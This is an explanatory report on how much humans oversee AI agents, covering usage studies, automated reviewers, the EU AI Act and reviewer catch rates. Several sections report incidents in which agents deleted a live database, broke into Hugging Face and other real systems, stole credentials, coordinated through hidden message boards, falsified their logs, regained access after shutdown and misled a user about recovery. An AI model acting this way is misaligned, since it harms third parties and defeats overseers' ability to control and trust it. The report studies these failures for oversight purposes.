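The 73% figure covers human involvement of any kind, not just approval before an action takes effect. It is also probably too high. Claude was nearly always right when it classified a call as having no human involved, but it sometimes counted a human who wasn't there. For example, an agent that moderates messages handles text from people who are not supervising it. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. At least 27% of the calls, or about 270,000, showed no sign of a person,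 and the number that nobody approved beforehand is presumably larger.

People were less involved in harder tasks. They were involved in some way in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% of calls on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Long tasks have too many steps for a person to comfortably approve each one.

Even at 0.8%, a million calls would include 8,000 irreversible actions. If 27% of those had no human involved, the same share as for calls in general, that would be about 2,160 actions. Many would be trivial, since Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer. Anthropic does not report whether people supervise irreversible actions more closely than others, which would be more useful to know. The 0.8% figure also depends on what agents spend their time doing. Coding agents make long series of file edits,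 each of which counts as a call, so they probably lower the irreversible share.

Claude also scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 means that nothing bad happens if the action goes wrong, and 10 means that it could cause substantial harm. Low autonomy means that the agent is following explicit instructions, and high autonomy means that it is operating independently. Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores:

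| What the agents were doing | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Planting code that steals access keys, disguised as a normal feature | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records for users who ask | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |

Most calls scored low for risk, while autonomy varied more widely. Anthropic believes many calls like the alarming ones in the top row were security tests, and it could not tell whether the cryptocurrency trades really happened. Claude scored the calls by general judgement rather than fixed criteria, so the scores are better for comparing actions than for judging how dangerous any one of them is. For example, autonomous cryptocurrency trading scored 2.2 for risk, which seems low for a market where lost money often cannot be recovered.

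### What people do as they gain experience

Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its own coding agent, which at the time asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A *turn* is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. Anthropic thinks that as users gain experience, they go from approving actions one at a time, which leaves little reason to interrupt, to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

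That is plausible, but the interruptions are weak evidence of careful supervision. Only 32% of them were to correct the agent or give it missing technical information. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had received enough help. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction however closely the user watches. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, found that how closely they monitor an agent depends on time and fatigue, as well as on how risky the task feels and how much they trust the agent.

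The agent's questions also provide some supervision. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These questions help only if Claude Code asks them at the right moments, and Anthropic did not establish whether it does.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest turns were getting longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

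### The tools that agents use

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examines 177,436 AI agent tools published between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein works at the UK government's AI Security Institute. The tools all use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI models to other software.

A language model sorted the tools into three groups. *Perception* tools read data, *reasoning* tools analyse it, and *action* tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending money. People with machine learning degrees labelled samples of the tools without seeing the model's answers, and their labels matched the model's 81% of the time.

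Stein estimated the use of each type of tool from monthly downloads, which were available for about a fifth of the packages that contain the tools. The share of action tools rose from 27% to 65% in 16 months. Much of the increase came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer.

Downloads are a rough measure of use. A developer might install a package once and run it every day, or never run it at all, and the method assumes that people use every tool in a package equally. Thirteen packages accounted for 79% of downloads on one of the two registries Stein used, so misclassifying one popular package could noticeably change the result. The increase is large enough that its direction is probably right, but it is a measure of what agents can do, not of how often somebody has to approve the action first.

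To estimate the stakes, Stein matched each tool to an occupation in O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database. The department surveys workers about how their decisions affect other people and their employer's reputation or finances, and scores the answers from 0 to 100. Stein treated occupations above 75 as high-stakes and those from 50 to 75 as medium-stakes. Most action tools supported medium-stakes occupations such as computer systems administration.

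This method scores the occupation rather than the action, so it can overstate or understate the stakes. Medical tools, for example, counted towards a high-stakes occupation, although they typically processed images and did not authorise prescriptions. A tool for systems administrators would count as medium-stakes even if it could delete a company's main database.

Finance was the main exception to the overall pattern, with more action tools than its high stakes would predict. Stein counted 47 packages that could carry out payments in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026, about 34 times as many. The number of public tools of all kinds grew about 36-fold over the same period, so payment tools seem to have grown about as fast as the market. The comparison is loose because one count is of packages and the other is of tools.

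### What the two studies miss

Anthropic's data covers only agents that run on its own models. Stein's data includes tools for any company's models, but only public tools. Banks and hospitals probably keep their most consequential tools private, so Stein's study may understate what agents can reach.

Neither study could see what happened after an agent acted. An agent that appears to issue a refund by itself may need an employee to release the money later, and an apparent payment may be part of a test. As a result, some agents look less supervised or more dangerous than they are. These errors partly offset those from private tools, but nobody knows by how much.

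*An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined the code of 1,723 open-source applications that connect models to tools. Of these, 37.2% asked for a person's approval before running a tool. In 77.2%, users chose in advance which tools or servers to switch on, and the model could then usually use them freely. The 20% with neither control let the model run any connected tool freely.

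These percentages are shares of applications, not actions, so an obscure program counts as much as one with a million users. Users may also turn off an approval step that a developer has built in. For example, 5ire, one of the applications in the sample, asks before running a tool but offers to allow that tool permanently. Majeed and colleagues therefore show more about what developers build than about how people use it.

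### When software does the approving

Claude Code's default settings have changed since both of the large studies. On 14 August 2026, "auto mode" became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A separate classifier checks each tool call and is meant to block those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. After a block, Claude usually looks for a safer way to do the task or asks the user. If the classifier blocks three calls in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for human approval.

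In October, Anthropic said it would extend this default to most of its Claude apps. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

By June 2026, many users had stopped approving actions individually. That month, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks. 62% of users had tried that mode or had told the agent to stop asking about certain commands. When Claude Code did ask for permission, users said yes 97% of the time, but they rejected 39% of the plans it presented before starting work.

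Many people may well approve requests without reading them, as Anthropic suggests based on the 97% approval rate. But the rate alone can't show this, because most requests are probably harmless. An automated reviewer at OpenAI, which isn't subject to fatigue, approves an even larger share.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe how that reviewer works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex can normally act without asking inside a *sandbox*, a restricted part of the computer. When it wants to do something outside, a second AI agent decides whether to allow it. The authors illustrate this with 10,000 actions inside the company:

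| Stage | Actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed inside the sandbox, with no approval needed | 9,280 |
| Went to the automated reviewer | 720 |
| Reviewer approved | 713 |
| Reviewer refused, and Codex found another way | 4 |
| Reviewer refused, and Codex stopped to ask a person | 3 |

A person had to decide on about 3 of every 10,000 actions. Under the older setting, 720 would have needed human approval, and nearly 93% would still have gone ahead without it. These proportions depend heavily on the kind of work and how the company sets up the sandbox, so they don't apply to agents in general.

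Cursor, another coding tool, also made automated review the default for new users. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that about 7% of chats in this mode interrupt the user at least once. One chat can contain many actions, so this figure is not comparable with OpenAI's.

Under automated review, a person who watches the screen is on the loop, but one who leaves the agent running overnight is out of the loop for nearly everything it does. The reviewer is also an AI model, so it is not an independent limit on the agent. A sandbox that blocks network access is closer to one, but only until the reviewer lets an action through.

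People are handing agents more work. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) put the total above 5 million in June, with knowledge workers other than developers making up about 20%. Doctors, lawyers and accountants cannot test an agent's output as easily as programmers can run code, so it may not be safe for them to adopt the habits of experienced programmers.

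People are also giving AI agents longer tasks. In December 2025, 2.1% of individual users gave Codex at least one task that would take an experienced person eight hours or more. By May 2026, 25.6% did. A language model estimated how long the tasks would take a person.

Johnston and colleagues found that 28.6% of OpenAI staff who used Codex ran five or more agents at once at some point during a week in June, while about two-thirds of outside users never ran more than one. The researchers did not measure how often people approved the agents' actions. OpenAI's staff are not typical users, but if others start to work as they do, approving each action will become impractical for many more people.

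## What can AI agents change in software, networks and laboratories?

An AI agent can change anything its login allows, including live websites, customer databases and cloud settings. Some agents have also broken into other systems. In July 2026 about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in a break-in at another company, and OpenAI found out a week after it ended. Agents in laboratories have less freedom because people still choose and load most of the materials.

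### What production access allows

Programmers usually work on a private copy of a program and then install the finished version on the *production* system, the one customers use. If an agent ruins the private copy, programmers can discard it, but an agent with production access changes the system customers are using.

Suppose an online shop starts charging customers twice. An agent with production access could find the faulty line of code, rewrite it, test it and install the new version at 3 am while the engineers are asleep. It could then look up the overcharged customers and refund them. These steps need different powers, and some are much easier to reverse than others:

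| Power | A plausible mistake | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Edit code | A new bug | Yes, from the saved history |
| Deploy code | The site fails for every customer | Usually within minutes, but not wrong payments already sent |
| Delete data | Customer records disappear | Only from a separate backup |
| Change cloud settings | Private files become public | The setting, yes; the leak, no |
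| Use credentials | The agent enters a system it doesn't need | Staff can cancel the credential, but not what the agent did with it |

*Credentials* are the passwords and digital keys that give access to a system. One system often stores credentials for others, which makes it hard to predict what an agent can reach. For example, a shop's manager may think an agent can reach only the shop's website, but a forgotten file on the web server may also contain the password to the shop's payment records.

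### How companies limit agents

Companies usually combine safeguards such as sandboxes, narrow permissions and approval gates for certain actions, but each has a weakness. An agent that builds software often has to download other software, so its sandbox needs an opening. Engineers tend to grant broad permissions because narrow ones keep interrupting the work. An approval gate works only if it covers every way an agent could take the action.

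Backups help after the other safeguards have failed, as long as the agent cannot delete them too. Monitoring can come too late if staff only read the logs the next day, but some monitors act immediately. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a monitor that looks for attempts to escape the company's test environments. The monitor blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

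### Mistakes within an agent's permissions

An agent can do damage without exceeding its authority. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic let Claude run a small office shop, where it could choose the stock and set the prices. Claude sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them, and lost money over the month. A later version did better in Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

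Tighter access controls would not have helped much, because the agent had to set prices and order stock to do its job. The shop's small budget kept the losses trivial.

Mistakes of this kind do more damage on a live system. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2026 that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had deleted and rebuilt an environment it was meant to fix. A service that shows customers their cloud costs was down for 13 hours in part of China. Amazon blamed the engineer's access settings, which were broader than intended, and said that any tool could have caused the same problem. That explanation is fair, but it also means that one overly broad setting was enough to let an agent take down a live service.

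### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, a coding platform. He had told the agent not to change anything without his permission, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies.

Nothing blocked the deletion. The agent then told Lemkin that he could not recover the data, but he restored it with the platform's rollback feature. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company said it would automatically separate development databases from production ones. With that separation, an agent that ignores an instruction can destroy only a test copy.

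### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents went further than Replit's by breaking through technical barriers. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software and had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. Each agent had to break into a practice program and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag, to prove it had succeeded. It could run code in a sandbox and install software from a store on OpenAI's network. It was not allowed to use the internet or contact agents working on other tasks.

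Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. Agents stuck on these tasks found that they could leave messages for one another in the software store. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from the safety group Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents left more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, or roughly ten a minute.

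The agents also found a way through the store to the internet, where they collected credentials that users of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, had accidentally exposed. OpenAI reports that between 11 and 13 July the agents used these credentials and previously unknown security flaws to run code on 41 of Hugging Face's live servers and copy four private code repositories. One agent reasoned that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but still put the goal first.

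OpenAI attributes the attack mainly to agents trying to cheat by looking up solutions. According to METR, the agents had already worked out how to produce the flags days before the attack, within hours of setting up the message board. But they believed that the scoring software would disqualify any flag they had not earned properly, and they wanted to learn how the software worked. METR's explanation fits the timing better, and it is also consistent with OpenAI's report that agents kept attacking after they had the right flag. OpenAI's scorer did not check how flags were obtained, so the attack could not have improved the agents' results.

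Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the attack on Hugging Face, so it did nothing to stop it. Activity fell on 12 July, when many of the agents' runs ended for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Other agents had meanwhile turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained administrator control of a group of research computers. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate. The next day it connected the two incidents and began removing the agents' access.

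OpenAI had missed several earlier chances. In late May, a team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, an alert led staff to similar activity, but they decided not to stop the test. In early July, the agents overloaded the software store and crashed it. Staff rebuilt it without recognising the message board's importance, and by 8 July agents had made a new message board.

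METR's investigation was limited to dates OpenAI chose, which excluded the later attack on OpenAI's own network. Three researchers spent only six days at the company and relied heavily on AI tools to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. Roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained small falsifications, because agents had learned to make one command look like another in the record. Investigators therefore cannot treat an agent's log as fully independent evidence of what it did.

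OpenAI says that its customers use these models under much stronger safeguards. In a test the company built afterwards, the ordinary ChatGPT setup could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. That is reassuring about ChatGPT, but companies run their newest models without some of these safeguards at the stage when they know least about those models.

### Claude's four break-ins

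OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, where it found four cases in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems during similar tests. Claude had to find a flag on a fictional network. It was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The instructions also did not specify which systems were off limits, so the boundary was much less clear than in the Replit or OpenAI cases.

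The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that happened to have the same name as the fictional target, and took several hundred rows of data. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it recognised in all four runs that the company's systems were real, but it never stopped for that reason. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped by itself once it concluded that the target was real.

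Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software comes. Fifteen real systems installed the package. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials stolen from that system to enter the company's database. PyPI's automatic defences removed the package after about an hour. In the fourth case, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task.

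The two victims Anthropic had reached by late July had not noticed anything. Anthropic found the first three cases about three months after the earliest one occurred, and took about seven months to find the fourth.

In July, Anthropic considered these incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. By September Anthropic had changed its mind, and it now describes the problem as biased reasoning combined with recklessness. Its researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence without the preceding events, and these copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. When the researchers reran the incident with stronger signs that the internet was real, Mythos 5 mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

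The September assessment is more convincing because the researchers tested what Claude had written about its beliefs. It also makes the research model's decision to stop less reassuring, since that model usually continued when Anthropic replayed the situation. But the configuration mistake still mattered, because none of the models could have reached a real company by the open route they used if the test environment had been properly isolated.

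Newer models take severely harmful actions less often, but still too often to be relied on. In a simulated version of the PyPI case, Mythos 5 took such an action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also ran its safeguards on the three incidents it had studied in depth. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of them. A separate monitor that reviews the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the PyPI attack, because it treated Claude's claim that nothing was real as true.

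### What happens when an agent loses its instructions

Agents can also exceed their authority because they no longer have the instruction that set the limit. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so on a long task the surrounding software replaces the earlier conversation with a summary, a step called *compaction*. The summary may keep the goal but omit a prohibition.

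In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this at a security laboratory of the Chinese company Tencent. In one task, a new version of a program had failed. The agent had to prepare a plan for restoring the old version, but leave the live system alone and wait for the person in charge. Partway through, the researchers replaced the conversation with a summary that mentioned the failure and the old version but left out the order to wait. The agent could then either ask for approval or make the change itself.

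They ran five models five times each on ten such tasks, which also included issuing refunds, disabling accounts and placing binding orders. All 250 runs put the agent under pressure to finish. The agent broke the original rule in 62% of them, but the rate differed widely between models:

| Model | Runs that broke the rule |
|---|---|
| Hy4-preview | 30% |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 42% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 62% |
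| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 84% |
| MiniMax-m2.7 | 92% |

The researchers then repeated all 250 runs with the original instructions still visible, and no agent broke a rule. In a further 100 runs, they shortened the conversation but kept the prohibitions in the summary, and again no agent broke a rule. The danger therefore came from leaving the prohibitions out of the summary, which developers can fix fairly easily by copying them into every summary.

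The true violation rate may be above zero, since a rate of 1% would produce no violations in 250 runs about 8% of the time. In a separate experiment on six other tasks, agents with intact instructions broke the rules in 28 of 300 runs (9.33%) when a forbidden action was available. There were no violations in the 600 runs where the forbidden action was unavailable, because none were possible. Removing the agent's access to a forbidden action is therefore a stronger safeguard than reminding it of the rule.

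The experiment does not show how often real agents lose their instructions, because the researchers removed the instructions on purpose. All the tools were simulated, and the five models did not include Claude or Gemini. An agent that never sees a prohibition is not exactly disobeying it, but a sensible employee would probably ask before changing a live system, and many of these agents made changes without asking.

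### Agents inside AI companies

AI companies use agents to write code, run experiments and test new models, so an agent there may work close to the systems that train and monitor other AI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises an assessment of whether agents running the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a *rogue deployment*, a group of agents that runs by itself without people's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one, but probably could not sustain it against serious countermeasures. Companies' monitoring of their own agents still has gaps, so the lack of an alert is weak evidence that nothing has happened.

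The Hugging Face incident happened after the assessment came out, and it fits both parts of the assessment's conclusion fairly well. Hundreds of agents pursued an unauthorised project, although OpenAI had started the agents itself and they were not hidden copies. OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts and closed 311 message-board locations within hours of understanding what was happening. Shutting down the whole family of models took longer. OpenAI reported the work complete on 23 July, then found another version still running on 29 July.

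Such activity may be easier to sustain than it sounds. On 19 July, agents based on a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the software store, and used them to regain administrator access. No single agent had to keep running for the project to continue, so a company that shuts down its agents also has to find whatever they left behind.

The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. METR wants companies to record such cases systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), METR's president argued that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have done. Outsiders now mostly learn these facts when a company chooses to disclose them.

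### Automated laboratories

In an automated laboratory, software chooses an experiment, robots carry it out, and the software uses the results to choose the next one. People normally set the goal and decide which equipment and materials are available. They may not approve each experiment, because the system is meant to run many of them quickly.

In 2023, Daniil Boiko and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University described Coscientist, an early laboratory agent built on a general-purpose model. It used GPT-4 to look up chemical reactions, choose quantities and write instructions for a robot that moves liquids. It successfully ran two well-known types of reaction, but people still had to carry the sample plates between machines.

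OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a much larger project in February 2026. GPT-5 designed mixtures, in batches, for making a protein outside living cells, and Ginkgo's robots tested more than 36,000 of these mixtures. The companies said this cut the cost of making the protein by 40%. People prepared and loaded the ingredients, and software checked that the robots could physically carry out each design. Such a check can catch an impossible volume of liquid, but it isn't meant for deciding whether an experiment is wise.

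The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory makes solid materials by mixing and heating powders. Its researchers chose 58 target compounds, and its software selected recipes, read the X-ray results and tried again when a recipe failed. The researchers reported in 2023 that the lab had made 41 of the targets in 17 days. Other chemists re-examined the data and argued that the lab had made no new materials, and that the mistake came largely from the software misreading the X-ray patterns. The robots probably did most of the physical work correctly, and the weak step was the software's judgement of what they had made. Other scientists were able to check that judgement before anyone relied on it.

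More laboratories may soon connect general-purpose models to their machines. Anthropic has begun an early trial of a Model Hardware Standard, a shared specification meant to let agents operate physical devices safely. It is initially open to a group of research laboratories and advanced manufacturers. A shared standard would save each laboratory from building its own connection, but a fault in it could affect many machines.

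There seems to be no public count of how often a person approves each experiment in laboratories like these. Control over materials is easier to identify. An agent cannot use a chemical that the laboratory has not stocked, so the stock limits what it can do regardless of its plan. That limit weakens if the agent can order supplies. Many companies that make DNA to order check customers and screen for dangerous sequences, but the checks vary between suppliers and countries. A laboratory can keep a firmer limit by requiring staff to approve every new material, even if the agent can decide how to combine those already in stock. Staff would still have to consider the combinations, since two ordinary chemicals can be dangerous together.

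## Does human review stop errors when it is required?

Human review stops some errors but misses many. In three tests from 2026, people supervising AI agents caught between about 14% and 60% of the mistakes or unwanted actions they were shown. Reviewers do better when they have the time, information and skill to disagree with the AI, which a legal requirement does not provide by itself.

### What the EU AI Act requires

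Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. These include AI for credit scoring, hiring, policing and decisions about public benefits, and AI that serves as a safety component in medical devices or critical infrastructure. The Act excludes military systems and mostly leaves cars, trains and aircraft to separate safety laws.

The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* does not generally require a person to approve each action. Developers must design a high-risk system so that people can understand its limits, notice when it goes wrong, override it and stop it safely. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A human on the loop can therefore satisfy the rule. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the rule is stricter, and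 two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Governments can waive this requirement for police and border control.

Organisations that use high-risk systems also have a duty to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, according to Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*.

None of this applies yet. The rules for stand-alone systems, including those in critical infrastructure, were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amendment in July moved the date to 2 December 2027. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

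The amendment also narrows the term "safety component" to software that its developer intends to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, which excludes software meant only to improve performance or convenience. Draft guidance in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* includes AI that adjusts traffic lights or monitors water pressure. It leaves out AI that forecasts electricity demand, even if bad forecasts could affect grid stability, because the link to harm is indirect. This exclusion is questionable, since a poor day-ahead schedule contributed to the Iberian blackout.

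AI agents may also fall outside Article 14. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the Act does not automatically classify agents as high-risk. They also argue that its oversight rules suit agents poorly because developers intend them to work largely without people.

### What a reviewer needs

A nurse who approves doses from an AI-controlled pump needs enough time to check each one, enough skill to recognise a bad dose, and information from a source other than the model, such as the patient's chart. The nurse must also be able to refuse a dose without being punished, and have another way to treat the patient.

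Many of the reviewers described earlier lacked at least one of these. Cigna's doctors and the officers reviewing Lavender's targets allegedly spent only seconds on each case, and UnitedHealth staff allegedly risked discipline for straying from the software's projections.

Approval prompts for AI agents often don't make clear what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had set the agent to approve everything automatically. In 31, including some of those 80, the prompt did not make the effect of the action clear. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains.

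*Let the Agent Do It?* found that users also want to know whether an action matches their request, whether they can undo it, and whether they could work out afterwards what happened. Even a well-informed reviewer can't stop an action that has already taken effect. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) therefore lists the power to stop an action among the requirements for oversight, along with an independent basis for judgement.

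### Wrong suggestions about mammograms

Automation bias can affect experts working in their own field. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues reported an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and used a standard scale to rate how suspicious each one looked. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they thought came from an AI, but the researchers had prepared the suggestions and made 12 of them deliberately wrong.

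| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. That group was small, and a laboratory test doesn't carry the consequences of a real diagnosis. A real product would also make far fewer mistakes than the fake AI did, which would reduce the total number of errors but might make radiologists less likely to notice the ones that remained.

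### People supervising AI agents

Programmers have a similar problem with code that looks finished. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed its tests in two, and passed its tests but contained a hidden error in the other two. The researchers had warned everyone that the tests covered only basic functions.

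Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 hidden errors for which the researchers had results. They usually didn't suspect the errors they missed, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of those cases. Tasks in which they found the error took 10.8 minutes on average, compared with 5.8 minutes for the others, though they probably spent some of the extra time fixing the code.

A visible failure may make people more careful, but not for long. Participants caught half of the hidden errors that came immediately after a visible failure. When one correct task came in between, they caught only one of 11. These numbers are small, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

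People without a technical background face a different problem, because an agent may do something useful that they never asked for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 such people to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

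People who had to approve each of an agent's 18 actions blocked 59.6% of the seven that went too far. In another group, a model allowed eight actions by itself and referred the other ten to the person, including all seven that went too far. That group blocked 53.9%, with far fewer interruptions. A third group wrote rules in advance and blocked only about 40%. They could have forbidden some actions outright, such as spending money, but they chose "ask me" for 81% of their rules and then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions the agent asked about.

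Yan's simulation had no real stakes, and whether some of the "unwanted" actions were unwanted depended on personal preference. Most participants were happy for the agent to call the airport and confirm a flight. Yan also added people to the rule-writing group without random assignment, which makes the comparison with that group less certain.

Anthropic's own test produced a much lower figure, according to the software site Hyrax. Testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this kind of decline "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

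Anthropic has an interest in this result because it was about to make auto mode the default. A high catch rate alone also doesn't show that a classifier is good, since one that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command. But asking people the same kind of question dozens of times could plausibly cause the decline over a session.

The three catch rates are not directly comparable, because finding a subtle coding error is harder than noticing an unrequested purchase. But people missed many errors in all three tests, even though they were supposed to be checking.

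### Does using AI wear down the skills that oversight needs?

Skilled reviewers may lose their skills. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

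That would mean doctors found an adenoma in about 60 fewer of every 1,000 patients examined without AI. But the study was observational, so AI may not have caused the whole drop. The total number of colonoscopies also rose from 795 to 1,382, and doctors may have been more tired. Three months seems a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of procedures, so the doctors may have become less attentive rather than less able.

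Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents will make this problem much more widespread. In their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". People who give their work to an agent practise it less, so they become worse at judging whether the agent did it properly. They then approve more of its actions by reflex. If developers treat those approvals as evidence of success when training the next model, that model may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim and approve.

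Mitchell and colleagues argue that people may not adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine gives them a page to evaluate, whereas an agent requires them to authorise actions in the middle of a long plan. That difference is real, but much of their evidence comes from self-reports and from other tasks, such as writing essays with a chatbot. Their warning about the training loop is plausible, but they do not show that the loop has happened.

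The programming experiment supports part of their argument. Dissanayake and colleagues found that advanced Python programmers fixed 57% of the hidden errors and beginners fixed 17%, so skill in the underlying work probably matters a lot. People who often used agents did no better or worse than others. This is evidence against the idea that practice with agents makes someone a good overseer, but it doesn't support the claim that frequent use quickly makes people worse. With only 36 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest effect in either direction.

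Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers regularly do the work without AI. This seems sensible even if the loss of skill turns out to be small, because somebody has to do the work when the AI is unavailable.

### Can a review requirement make things worse?

Ben Green, a researcher on government algorithms, examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that people mostly cannot do the oversight these policies expect of them. A promise of human review can still make a flawed system seem acceptable, so an agency adopts software it would otherwise have had to reject. When the software fails, the blame can fall on the employee who approved its output instead of on the people who built or bought it.

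Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to have evidence that their proposed form of oversight works. The public would be able to review the plan before agencies adopted the system.

Green's criticism applies to companies too. UnitedHealth's defence that clinical staff took part in coverage decisions is reassuring only if those staff could realistically disagree with nH Predict. But abolishing review requirements would not help patients, because insurers would have even less reason to involve a doctor. It would be better to measure whether review works. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system effectively, but it doesn't require companies to measure how many errors their overseers catch.

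### What happens when the volume grows

Suppose a company's reviewer checks 1,000 agent actions in an eight-hour day, which leaves about 29 seconds for each. Five of the actions are errors, and the reviewer catches 60% of them, so two get through. The company then runs ten times as many actions with the same reviewer, who now has less than three seconds for each.

| Arrangement | Errors made | Errors stopped | Errors let through |
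|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 actions, reviewer catches 60% | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 10,000 actions, reviewer still catches 60% | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| 10,000 actions, catch rate falls to 20% | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| 10,000 actions, software flags 500 for review | 50 | 27 | 23 |

If the amount of work rises tenfold and the catch rate falls to 20%, twenty times as many errors get through. Every action would still have human approval, so the company's records would look as good as before. Hiring nine more reviewers would restore the original 29 seconds but remove much of the saving from using agents.

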